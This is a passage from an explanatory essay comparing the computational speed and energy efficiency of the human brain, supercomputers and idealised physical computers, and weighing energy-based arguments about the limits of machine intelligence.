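The brain's count is the least certain number in the first table. It stays last in speed across Carlsmith's whole plausible range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In the energy ranking, it stays above LineShine and below the ideal computers, and the only machine it passes is the black hole, at about 2×10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Counting only the bits that spikes carry would give the brain 8.6×10⁹ bits per joule and put it last on both measures. But that count leaves out everything that happens at the synapses, so it is more comparable to the amount of data a computer sends between its parts than to the amount of arithmetic it does.

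LineShine also does not represent all present hardware. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has a peak of 1.9×10¹³ 4-bit FLOPs per joule, so a brain equivalent to less than about 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s would do less computation per joule than the chip.

Converting everything to FLOPs changes more positions in the ranking. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how many bits one FLOP has to erase. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10, which allows 3×10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule at the Landauer limit. Tkachenko gives a minimum of roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a 32-bit FLOP, or about 35 erasures, which is also close to the number of bits in the result.

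Both figures are low for an ordinary chip, whose gates discard information throughout the calculation. The number of gates grows roughly with the square of the precision, so a 64-bit multiplier has about 20,000 gates, compared with 320 for an 8-bit one. The table assumes that every gate performs one logical operation and, in machines that work by erasure, erases one bit.

| Machine | Operations per joule, as first counted | 8-bit FLOPs per joule | 64-bit FLOPs per joule |
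|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop | 1.3×10²⁴ | 4×10²¹ | 7×10¹⁹ |
| Solar computer at 2.73 K | 3.8×10²² | 1×10²⁰ | 2×10¹⁸ |
| 20-watt computer at 300 K | 3.5×10²⁰ | 1×10¹⁸ | 2×10¹⁶ |
| Solar computer at 300 K | 3.3×10²⁰ | 1×10¹⁸ | 2×10¹⁶ |
| Black hole | about 10¹⁵ | 3×10¹² | 5×10¹⁰ |
| Human brain | 5×10¹³ | 5×10¹³ | 5×10¹³ |
| LineShine | 5.2×10¹⁰ | not measured | 5.2×10¹⁰ |

The black hole drops below the brain at 8 bits and to about LineShine's level at 64 bits. The conversion also changes one place in the speed ranking. At 64 bits, the 20-watt computer would perform only 3.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a sixth of LineShine's speed. It would still perform more than 300,000 times as many FLOP per joule.

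The laptop's lead over the cold solar computer depends on how the arithmetic is done. If the solar computer needed only Forethought's 10 erasures per 8-bit FLOP, while the laptop still had to perform all 320 logical operations, the two would be within 10 per cent of each other. At 64 bits, the solar computer would be well ahead under the same rule.

The brain's place in the ranking depends little on the temperature assumed for the computers. An ideal computer that erased a bit at every step would have to run at about two billion kelvin before its operations per joule fell to the brain's FLOPs per joule. Even at 320 erasures per FLOP, it would have to run at more than six million kelvin. The cold solar computer's place is less secure, because a sphere cannot radiate the computer's heat at 2.73 K. At 4 K it would still perform 2.6×10²² erasures per joule and keep second place, and it would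 stay ahead of the 20-watt computer up to about 285 K.

The brain's lead over LineShine shrinks but remains when more of the energy that supports a person is counted. Including the whole body's 100 watts cuts the lead from a factor of 960 to about 190. Including each person's share of humanity's energy use, about 2,500 watts, cuts it to 8, although LineShine's figure still leaves out its cooling. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, however, including that share would put LineShine ahead.

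The laptop ranks first because of its assumed error rate. It erases one bit for every 7.5 billion operations, while the solar computers erase one at every step. If the solar computer at 300 K made errors as rarely as the laptop and erased nothing else, it could in principle do 2.5×10³⁰ operations per joule, about two million times as many as the laptop, because each erasure takes less energy in cooler surroundings. It would have to run slowly to keep friction low. If the laptop made more than one error in about 210 million operations, it would rank below the cold solar computer.

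Preparing the machine for its next job also takes energy. *Bits per Joule*, a forum post about a paper on the thermodynamics of intelligence, argues that a fair account of a quantum computer covers a closed cycle, including setting up the quantum bits, measuring them and correcting their errors. The Landauer limit then still applies. Erasing all 2×10³¹ bits of the laptop's memory at its own temperature would release 1.2×10¹⁷ joules, more than the energy in its mass. But the laptop radiates that much every 0.3 nanoseconds, so erasing the memory would noticeably lower its efficiency only if its jobs were extremely short.

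Turning waste heat back into work would move the black hole from fifth place to first. With an ideal engine at room temperature, the laptop would reach 2.6×10³⁰ operations per joule. The black hole's radiation is far hotter, at about 10²³ K, so the same engine would release only about 2×10⁻⁴ joules of the black hole's 9×10¹⁶ joules as heat. The black hole would then perform more than 10³⁵ operations per joule. Nobody knows how to build such an engine for either machine.

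The choice of one kilogram also matters, because a black hole's operations per joule grow with the cube of its mass. Based on the first table's figures, a 70-kilogram black hole would match the 20-watt computer in operations per joule, and one of about 1.1 tonnes would match the one-kilogram laptop.

| Order per joule | Lead | What would reverse it | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-watt computer at 300 K above the brain | 7 million | A brain worth more than 2×10¹⁹ 8-bit FLOP/s | Yes |
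| Brain above LineShine | 960 | A brain worth less than 10¹² FLOP/s | Yes, with the brain's own 20 watts |
| Cold solar computer above the one at 300 K | 115 | Failing to keep it colder | Yes |
| Laptop above the cold solar computer | 35 | More errors, or fewer erasures per FLOP | No |
| 20-watt computer above the solar one at 300 K | 1.05 | Counting unused sunlight for both | No, a tie |
| Laptop above the black hole | 1 billion | Reusing the heat, or a heavier black hole | No |
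| Black hole above the brain | 20 | Counting the logical operations in a FLOP | No |

### Signs of a faulty comparison

Most of the unstable places come from a few mistakes that are easy to spot in other comparisons too.

- Mixed units. LineShine's 52 billion FLOPs per joule seem to be 9.8 orders of magnitude below the 300 K limit of 3.5×10²⁰ erasures. Forethought compares 8-bit FLOPs at the limit with about 10¹³ FLOPs per joule on the chips of 2025, and finds a gap of 6.5 orders. FLOPs of different precision are different units as well. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), lower precision raises LineShine's score 3.6-fold and that of CHIE-4, a Japanese machine, 24.4-fold.

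- A maximum set against an average. LineShine is the fastest supercomputer by measured speed, but El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak, 2.82×10¹⁸ FLOP/s against 2.74×10¹⁸, so comparing one machine's peak with the other's benchmark score can produce either ranking. Brains are open to the same mistake. The solar computer post uses a neuron's maximum firing rate, and Freitas's 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second for a neuron is hundreds of times the 2 bits per second that a neuron sends at one spike per second.

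- A limit set against a measurement. The 20-watt computer's lead of seven million over the brain compares the best that physics allows with an estimate of what evolution achieved. The brain has a Landauer limit too, and per joule it is practically the same as the ideal computer's, because both come from the same formula at nearly the same temperature. The lead of seven million is an estimate of the room for improvement and does not show that anyone can build the better machine.

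- Energy held taken for energy spent. A figure of a few times 10³³ "operations per joule", like Özkural's, is a sign that somebody has dropped the "per second" from the quantum speed limit. A sentience quotient near +50 presented as energy efficiency has the same fault.

- Cooling left out. Freitas's +23 for superconducting gates includes only the gates. Such gates typically work at about 4 K, where even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 K would use 74 times as much power as the gates themselves. Ordinary machines need cooling too. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory circulates 19 to 34 million litres of water a day through El Capitan, and the pumps and cooling towers need power of their own. For the solar computer, the missing part is the radiator, which at 4 K would be about a third of a light-year across.

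## Which measure suits which question about the upper limit of intelligence

El Capitan is faster than the brain, but the brain computes more per joule and per kilogram. Each of these three measures is useful for a different question about how capable a mind could be.

| Question | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What can a mind work out before a deadline? | Operations per second, and signal delay | El Capitan leads the brain 1,800-fold |
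| How much thinking can a steady energy supply support? | Operations per joule × power supplied | The brain leads El Capitan 820-fold |
| How much thinking can a fixed store of energy ever support? | Operations per joule × energy stored | The brain leads El Capitan 820-fold |
| How much can a mind of limited size do? | Operations per second per kilogram, or per square metre of surface | The brain leads El Capitan 230-fold per kilogram |
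| How much room is there above the human brain? | Operations per joule at equal power | An ideal 20-watt computer leads the brain about 22,000-fold |

### Deadlines, energy supplies and size

Suppose somebody has one minute to solve a problem that takes 10¹⁸ operations. El Capitan would finish in about half a second and use 16 million joules. A brain would use only 20,000 joules, but it would miss the deadline because it would take about 17 minutes.

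In a very large machine, the time signals take to cross it also matters. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) describes two imaginary computers. Zeus is a solid ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, and Uranos is a swarm of machines around the Sun at the Earth's distance. Uranos performs 10⁵¹ operations per second and Zeus 10⁴⁹, but a signal between two parts of the machine takes 660 seconds on average in Uranos and 0.03 seconds in Zeus.

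In one second, a part of Uranos can send a signal and get a reply only from parts within half a light-second. Those parts make up one four-millionth of the machine and perform about 2.5×10⁴⁴ operations per second. In the same time, a part of Zeus can exchange signals with the whole machine. On these figures, Zeus has more computation within reach for deadlines shorter than about 200 seconds, and Uranos has more for longer ones.

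When the energy supply is fixed, computation per joule determines how much thinking it can support. Sharma applies this to humanity's total power use, about 2.0×10¹³ watts. AI hardware in 2026 performs roughly 10¹² FLOPs per joule after losses such as cooling and idle time, so all of that power would support 2×10²⁵ FLOP/s. That equals 2 billion brains at Sharma's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each, or 20 billion at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Data centres used only about 0.24 per cent of humanity's energy in 2024, and most of their work was not AI. Sharma concludes that the amount of machine thinking is limited by how people allocate energy rather than by physical capacity.

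The kind of operation matters here too. Zeus and Uranos compute almost reversibly, so they perform far more operations than erasures. Uranos performs a hundred times as many operations per second as Zeus, but its much greater power lets it erase about 3×10¹³ times as many bits per second. (Sandberg's text gives a factor of 10²², which does not match the erasure rates in the same paper.) Uranos therefore has a much larger lead in work that constantly takes in new data and discards old data, because that work requires erasures.

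With the same fixed store of energy, whether a brain or a computer has done more computation can depend on when their totals are compared. If a brain and El Capitan each received the 9×10¹⁶ joules in one kilogram of matter, El Capitan would use up its energy in 96 years, after 5.5×10²⁷ operations. By then the brain would have done less than a thousandth as many. The brain would pass El Capitan's total after about 170,000 years, and its energy would last for 142 million years.

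A very long-lived mind would need growing memory as well as energy. Sandberg points out that a mind confined to a fixed region has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. It could then go on computing without having any new thoughts. To avoid this, its memory has to grow at least as fast as the number of bits needed to count the steps it has taken.

A mind of limited size has to get rid of its heat through its surface:

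operations per second = operations per joule × watts per square metre × surface area

Sandberg derives that a solid ball cooled only by radiating into space can have a radius of at most 3σT⁴ ÷ p, where p is the heat produced per cubic metre. Brain tissue produces about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, so at body temperature the ball could have a radius of 11 centimetres, enough for about four brains. If each operation took a tenth of the energy, the ball could be ten times as wide and hold a thousand times as much tissue. Efficiency therefore matters more for a compact mind than for one that can spread out. Coolant pipes and large radiators would relax the limit, but they would make the machine larger.

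To find out how much more computation a computer could do than the brain, we have to compare them at equal power. At 320 erasures per 8-bit FLOP, the ideal 20-watt computer at 300 K would perform 2.2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 22,000 times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The best possible ordinary chip using 4-bit numbers would reach about 90 times that estimate, and a slow reversible computer with enough hardware could exceed both.

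### Why efficiency sets no ceiling

Operations per joule is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of a brain or computer. Freitas's sentience quotient, which divides processing rate by mass, also leaves out size. It puts honeybees within a few points of humans because both have brains made of similar neurons, even though a honeybee has about a million neurons and a person has 86 billion.

A large, inefficient machine can therefore outperform a small, efficient one. At Sharma's 10¹² FLOPs per joule, a data centre that draws one gigawatt performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, as much as a million brains at Carlsmith's estimate. The brains would need only 20 megawatts, so the data centre is 50 times less efficient.

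A limit on efficiency limits a machine's ability only if something also limits how much power it can use, such as the supply of electricity, its price, or the difficulty of removing heat. These limits may hardly matter for a machine that matches one person, but they matter more for one that has to outthink all of humanity.

### The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that present chip technology would need far too much energy to produce a mind well beyond human level. They estimate its power use by multiplying four numbers:

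power = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

The estimate of the efficiency gap is based on a simulation from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great detail. The simulation covered 10 million neurons, drew 270 kilowatts and took more than 8 hours to reproduce one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to a human brain of 10¹¹ neurons, which gives 2.7 gigawatts, and compare it with the 12 watts they assume for a real brain. They multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than a real brain, and arrive at a gap of 2.7×10¹³.

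The calculation uses 8 billion brains, the world's population, because human achievements come from groups. It uses a margin of 3 because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Surpassing all 8 billion people by that margin would take 7.8×10²⁴ watts, more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing one person by the same margin would take 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

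Stiefel and Coggan use 9×10⁸ as the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts. The correct ratio is 2.3×10⁸, so their results are about four times too high. This hardly affects their conclusion. Their more important assumption is that any machine as intelligent as a human must do as much computing as a brain, however it is built. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

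Sandberg rejected this assumption in 2016, when replying to Krauss's similar argument. The energy needed for a mental task depends on how a system carries it out. A person may need an hour to sort a thousand items, which takes 72,000 joules at 20 watts. A computer does it in microseconds, so even at 100 watts it uses a small fraction of a joule. Sandberg also expects special-purpose hardware to save one or two orders of magnitude, on top of the savings from simpler neuron models. The brain shows that a system can be at least that efficient, but other designs may need less energy.

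The simulation also suggests that the gap is too large. At the speed Stiefel and Coggan give for the computer, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take about 4×10²³ FLOP/s. That is about 60 times the number of bits a brain could erase per second on 20 watts, so the simulation probably does a lot of arithmetic that the brain's abilities don't depend on. Stiefel and Coggan, however, consider their estimate a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells.

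The table shows how much the answer depends on this. The last two rows use Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each brain.

| Basis of the estimate | Three times one brain (watts) | Three times 8 billion brains (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 9.7×10¹⁴ | 7.8×10²⁴ |
| The same, with the division corrected | 2.4×10¹⁴ | 1.9×10²⁴ |
| AI hardware in 2026, at 10¹² FLOPs per joule | 3,000 | 2.4×10¹³ |
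| Ordinary chips at their engineering limit | 0.6 | 5×10⁹ |

In the third row, outperforming one brain takes about as much power as a few kettles, while outperforming all human brains takes slightly more than humanity's whole energy supply. Energy would be an obstacle for a machine that had to match everyone at once, but not a permanent one, because chips at their engineering limit could do the same on 5 gigawatts. A machine probably would not have to match everyone, either. Most people are not working on the same problem, and Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that ten people together don't achieve ten times as much as one.

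Language models offer a rough test of the claim that computers are 2.7×10¹³ times less efficient than brains. If that were true, a question that takes a person 12 seconds would take a computer about 4×10¹⁵ joules. Elsworth and colleagues measured 864 joules for a median Gemini prompt. Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as a counterexample, because they exclude success in limited domains, including written text, and require a machine to match the highest human abilities. This excludes most of the available evidence, which makes their argument hard to test.

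In a preprint, Stiefel and Coggan called energy use a "hard limit" that would prevent superintelligence. They were more cautious in the published article, where they called superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer architectures and suggested that hardware modelled on biology might solve the problem.

Takahashi (2018) takes a position between the two sides in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, arguing that the laws of physics don't rule out a mass-produced device that computes as much as a brain, but that going far beyond humans on conventional digital computers would take a lot of energy. This claim is easier to defend than one that specifies a fixed number of watts.

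### Bits learned per joule

Operations per joule counts every step of a computation, including steps that achieve nothing. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) instead propose counting what a system learns and what it can control.

One way to measure learning is to assume that the environment has hidden settings, which the designer of the test specifies. The score is the number of new bits of information about those settings that the system holds in memory afterwards, divided by the energy used. For example, if a maze has eight equally likely layouts, a robot that works out which one it is in has learned 3 bits. It scores nothing for remembering the colour of the walls, unless the colour is one of the settings.

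A quantity called empowerment measures control by how many different outcomes a system can reliably bring about. A robot that can reach any of 16 rooms has 4 bits of control. If a trip takes 200 joules on average, the robot has 0.02 bits of control per joule. The score depends on the options that the robot's body and surroundings allow, not on whether the robot chooses well among them.

Takahashi and Hayashi show that learning has a thermodynamic limit when a system uses the same memory again and again. The proof has three steps. First, the system can learn about the hidden settings only through its data, so it cannot gain more bits about the settings than it gains about the data. Second, an inequality based on work by Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert limits what it can gain about the data:

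bits learned ≤ (ΔS + Q ÷ T) ÷ (k ln 2)

Here Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and ΔS is the increase in the memory's own entropy. Third, a memory in repeated use cannot keep gaining entropy, so ΔS averages zero. This leaves

bits learned ÷ Q ≤ 1 ÷ (kT ln 2)

At 300 K the limit is 3.5×10²⁰ bits per joule, the same as for erasures. The inequality assumes that the surroundings are at a single temperature and that the learner and data source never change at the same moment.

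This limit is compatible with reversible computing, which has no upper limit on operations per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi give the example of a machine that starts with n blank bits of memory and copies n hidden bits into them. Such copying is reversible, so the machine can learn all n bits while releasing almost no heat. But the memory is then full, and blanking it to learn something new takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per random bit. The limit disappears only if the blank memory comes from outside the machine and the calculation leaves out the energy used to prepare it.

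A machine that fills and clears a memory of 10¹² bits must release at least 2.9×10⁻⁹ joules each time at room temperature. Between filling and clearing, it can perform any number of reversible operations on the stored data. If the original bits haven't changed, it could avoid the heat by reversing the copying that filled the memory, but it would then lose the stored data.

It is difficult to measure how many bits a real AI model has learned, because nobody can list the hidden settings behind all human writing. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how well the model compresses text instead. They compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The smaller model uses 3.44 bits to encode each token of a test text, and the larger uses 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 450 million bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion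 joules more, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule of training.

That number depends on the length of the test. With ten billion tokens, it would be 1 bit per joule, although neither model would have learned anything more. The number is useful for comparing models on the same test, but not for measuring how close a model is to the thermodynamic limit.

### Watts per intelligence and useful structure

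*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) instead defines a system's intelligence as its performance on a set of tasks, weighted by difficulty, and divides the system's power by that score. This measure is roughly the inverse of Saad-Falcon and colleagues' accuracy per watt.

Perrier derives a minimum from Landauer's limit. Suppose a system needs N erasures to do its tasks in a time t, and its hardware uses F times the minimum energy for each. Its power is then F × N × kT ln 2 ÷ t. Perrier also assumes that the intelligence score is at most α × N, where α is the useful intelligence gained per erasure. Dividing the power by the score gives

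watts per unit of intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × t)

The result depends on the assumption that intelligence requires erasure. Perrier argues that it does because planning merges possible histories and overwrites memories. But the same plan may need far fewer erasures with Bennett's reversible method, in which case neither α nor the minimum has a fixed value. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the approach applies. A sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), studies structures that a system can reuse to save energy across a family of tasks, much as a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up.

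Even a perfect measure of watts per unit of intelligence would not identify the more capable system. A 20-watt machine that scores 0.5 out of 1 on a test uses 40 watts per unit, while a 2,000-watt machine that scores 0.9 uses about 2,200. The first is 55 times better by this measure, although the second is more capable.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring ability and efficiency separately. Ability, called adaptive reach, is the average chance of success across many environments. Efficiency is the useful information gained per joule lost as heat, where information is useful only if it concerns something that matters for the system's goal. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency but can still have high adaptive reach.

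Djordjevic illustrates this with three simple agents. Each sees two random bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises every combination, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Erasures while learning | Useful bits per erasure | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
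| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every combination | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Remembers the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents both get every answer right in training, but the memoriser does much worse when the environment contains more irrelevant detail. Counting all stored bits would reverse their ranking, because the memoriser stores 2 bits for 24 erasures, or 0.083 per erasure. Takahashi and Hayashi's measure would have the same problem if the test's designer included the irrelevant bit among the hidden settings.

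Djordjevic's measure has the opposite weakness, since somebody has to decide what counts as useful. For an animal this might be survival, but for a machine it depends on the goals people set. The example also assumes that the simple agents need two erasures per round and the memoriser three, so it doesn't show that learning a rule generally takes less energy.

### From more computation to more intelligence

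Operations per second and operations per joule don't measure how much more intelligent a faster machine would be. In many problems, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that extra computing power helps only a little. Takahashi describes the benefit as generally logarithmic. If looking one step further ahead doubles the work, the solar computer, which is 1.5×10²² times as fast as humanity, could look 73 steps further ahead in the same time. It does six million times as many operations per joule, so it could look 22 steps further ahead on the same energy. A better algorithm that ignores hopeless options could gain as much without new hardware.

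Özkural analyses a method of learning by trial and error that searches through possible programs until it finds one that explains the data. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles the search. Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations, enough to guarantee finding a program of only about 400 bits, or 50 typed characters.

Existing knowledge can greatly reduce the number of trials. A learner that could find the same 400 bits in ten separate pieces of 40 bits would need only about 10¹³ trials, which El Capitan would finish in about six microseconds at one operation per trial. What a mind already knows, and whether it can break a problem into parts, can therefore matter more than any difference in hardware.

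Data can also run out before computing power does. The first step in Takahashi and Hayashi's proof implies that no amount of computation can extract more information about the world than the data contain. New data may require experiments, which take as long as the physical process being studied. Takahashi notes that simulating an unfamiliar process is often slower still, because the simulation has to work at a finer level of detail than the process itself.

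Returns diminish fairly regularly for language models, because the avoidable part of their prediction error typically falls as a small power of the computation used in training. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11 per cent of that error, and halving the error takes about a million times the computation. If the exponent is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times. But a small reduction in prediction error may bring a large improvement in ability. Stiefel and Coggan's comparison with chimpanzees gives some support to this, since human brains are only three times as large but human achievements are vastly greater. However, human brains also differ in structure, and people inherit knowledge from earlier generations.

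Some work cannot be split among processors. If 5 per cent of a task has to happen one step after another, even an unlimited number of processors can finish it only 20 times as fast as one. This seriously limits the largest machines, whose speed comes almost entirely from many parts working at once. A decision that involves the whole brain takes about a tenth of a second. Signals in Zeus take about 0.03 seconds to travel between parts, so it could make perhaps 30 such decisions per second, three times as many as a person, despite performing 10³⁴ times as many operations. Uranos would need 11 minutes for each decision.

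Sandberg suggests that a large mind could work around these delays as people do. Fast, specialised parts of the human brain handle most perception and movement, and slower processes act only when needed. A planet-sized mind could have many more such levels, with most of the thinking done locally and only a few decisions involving the whole machine.
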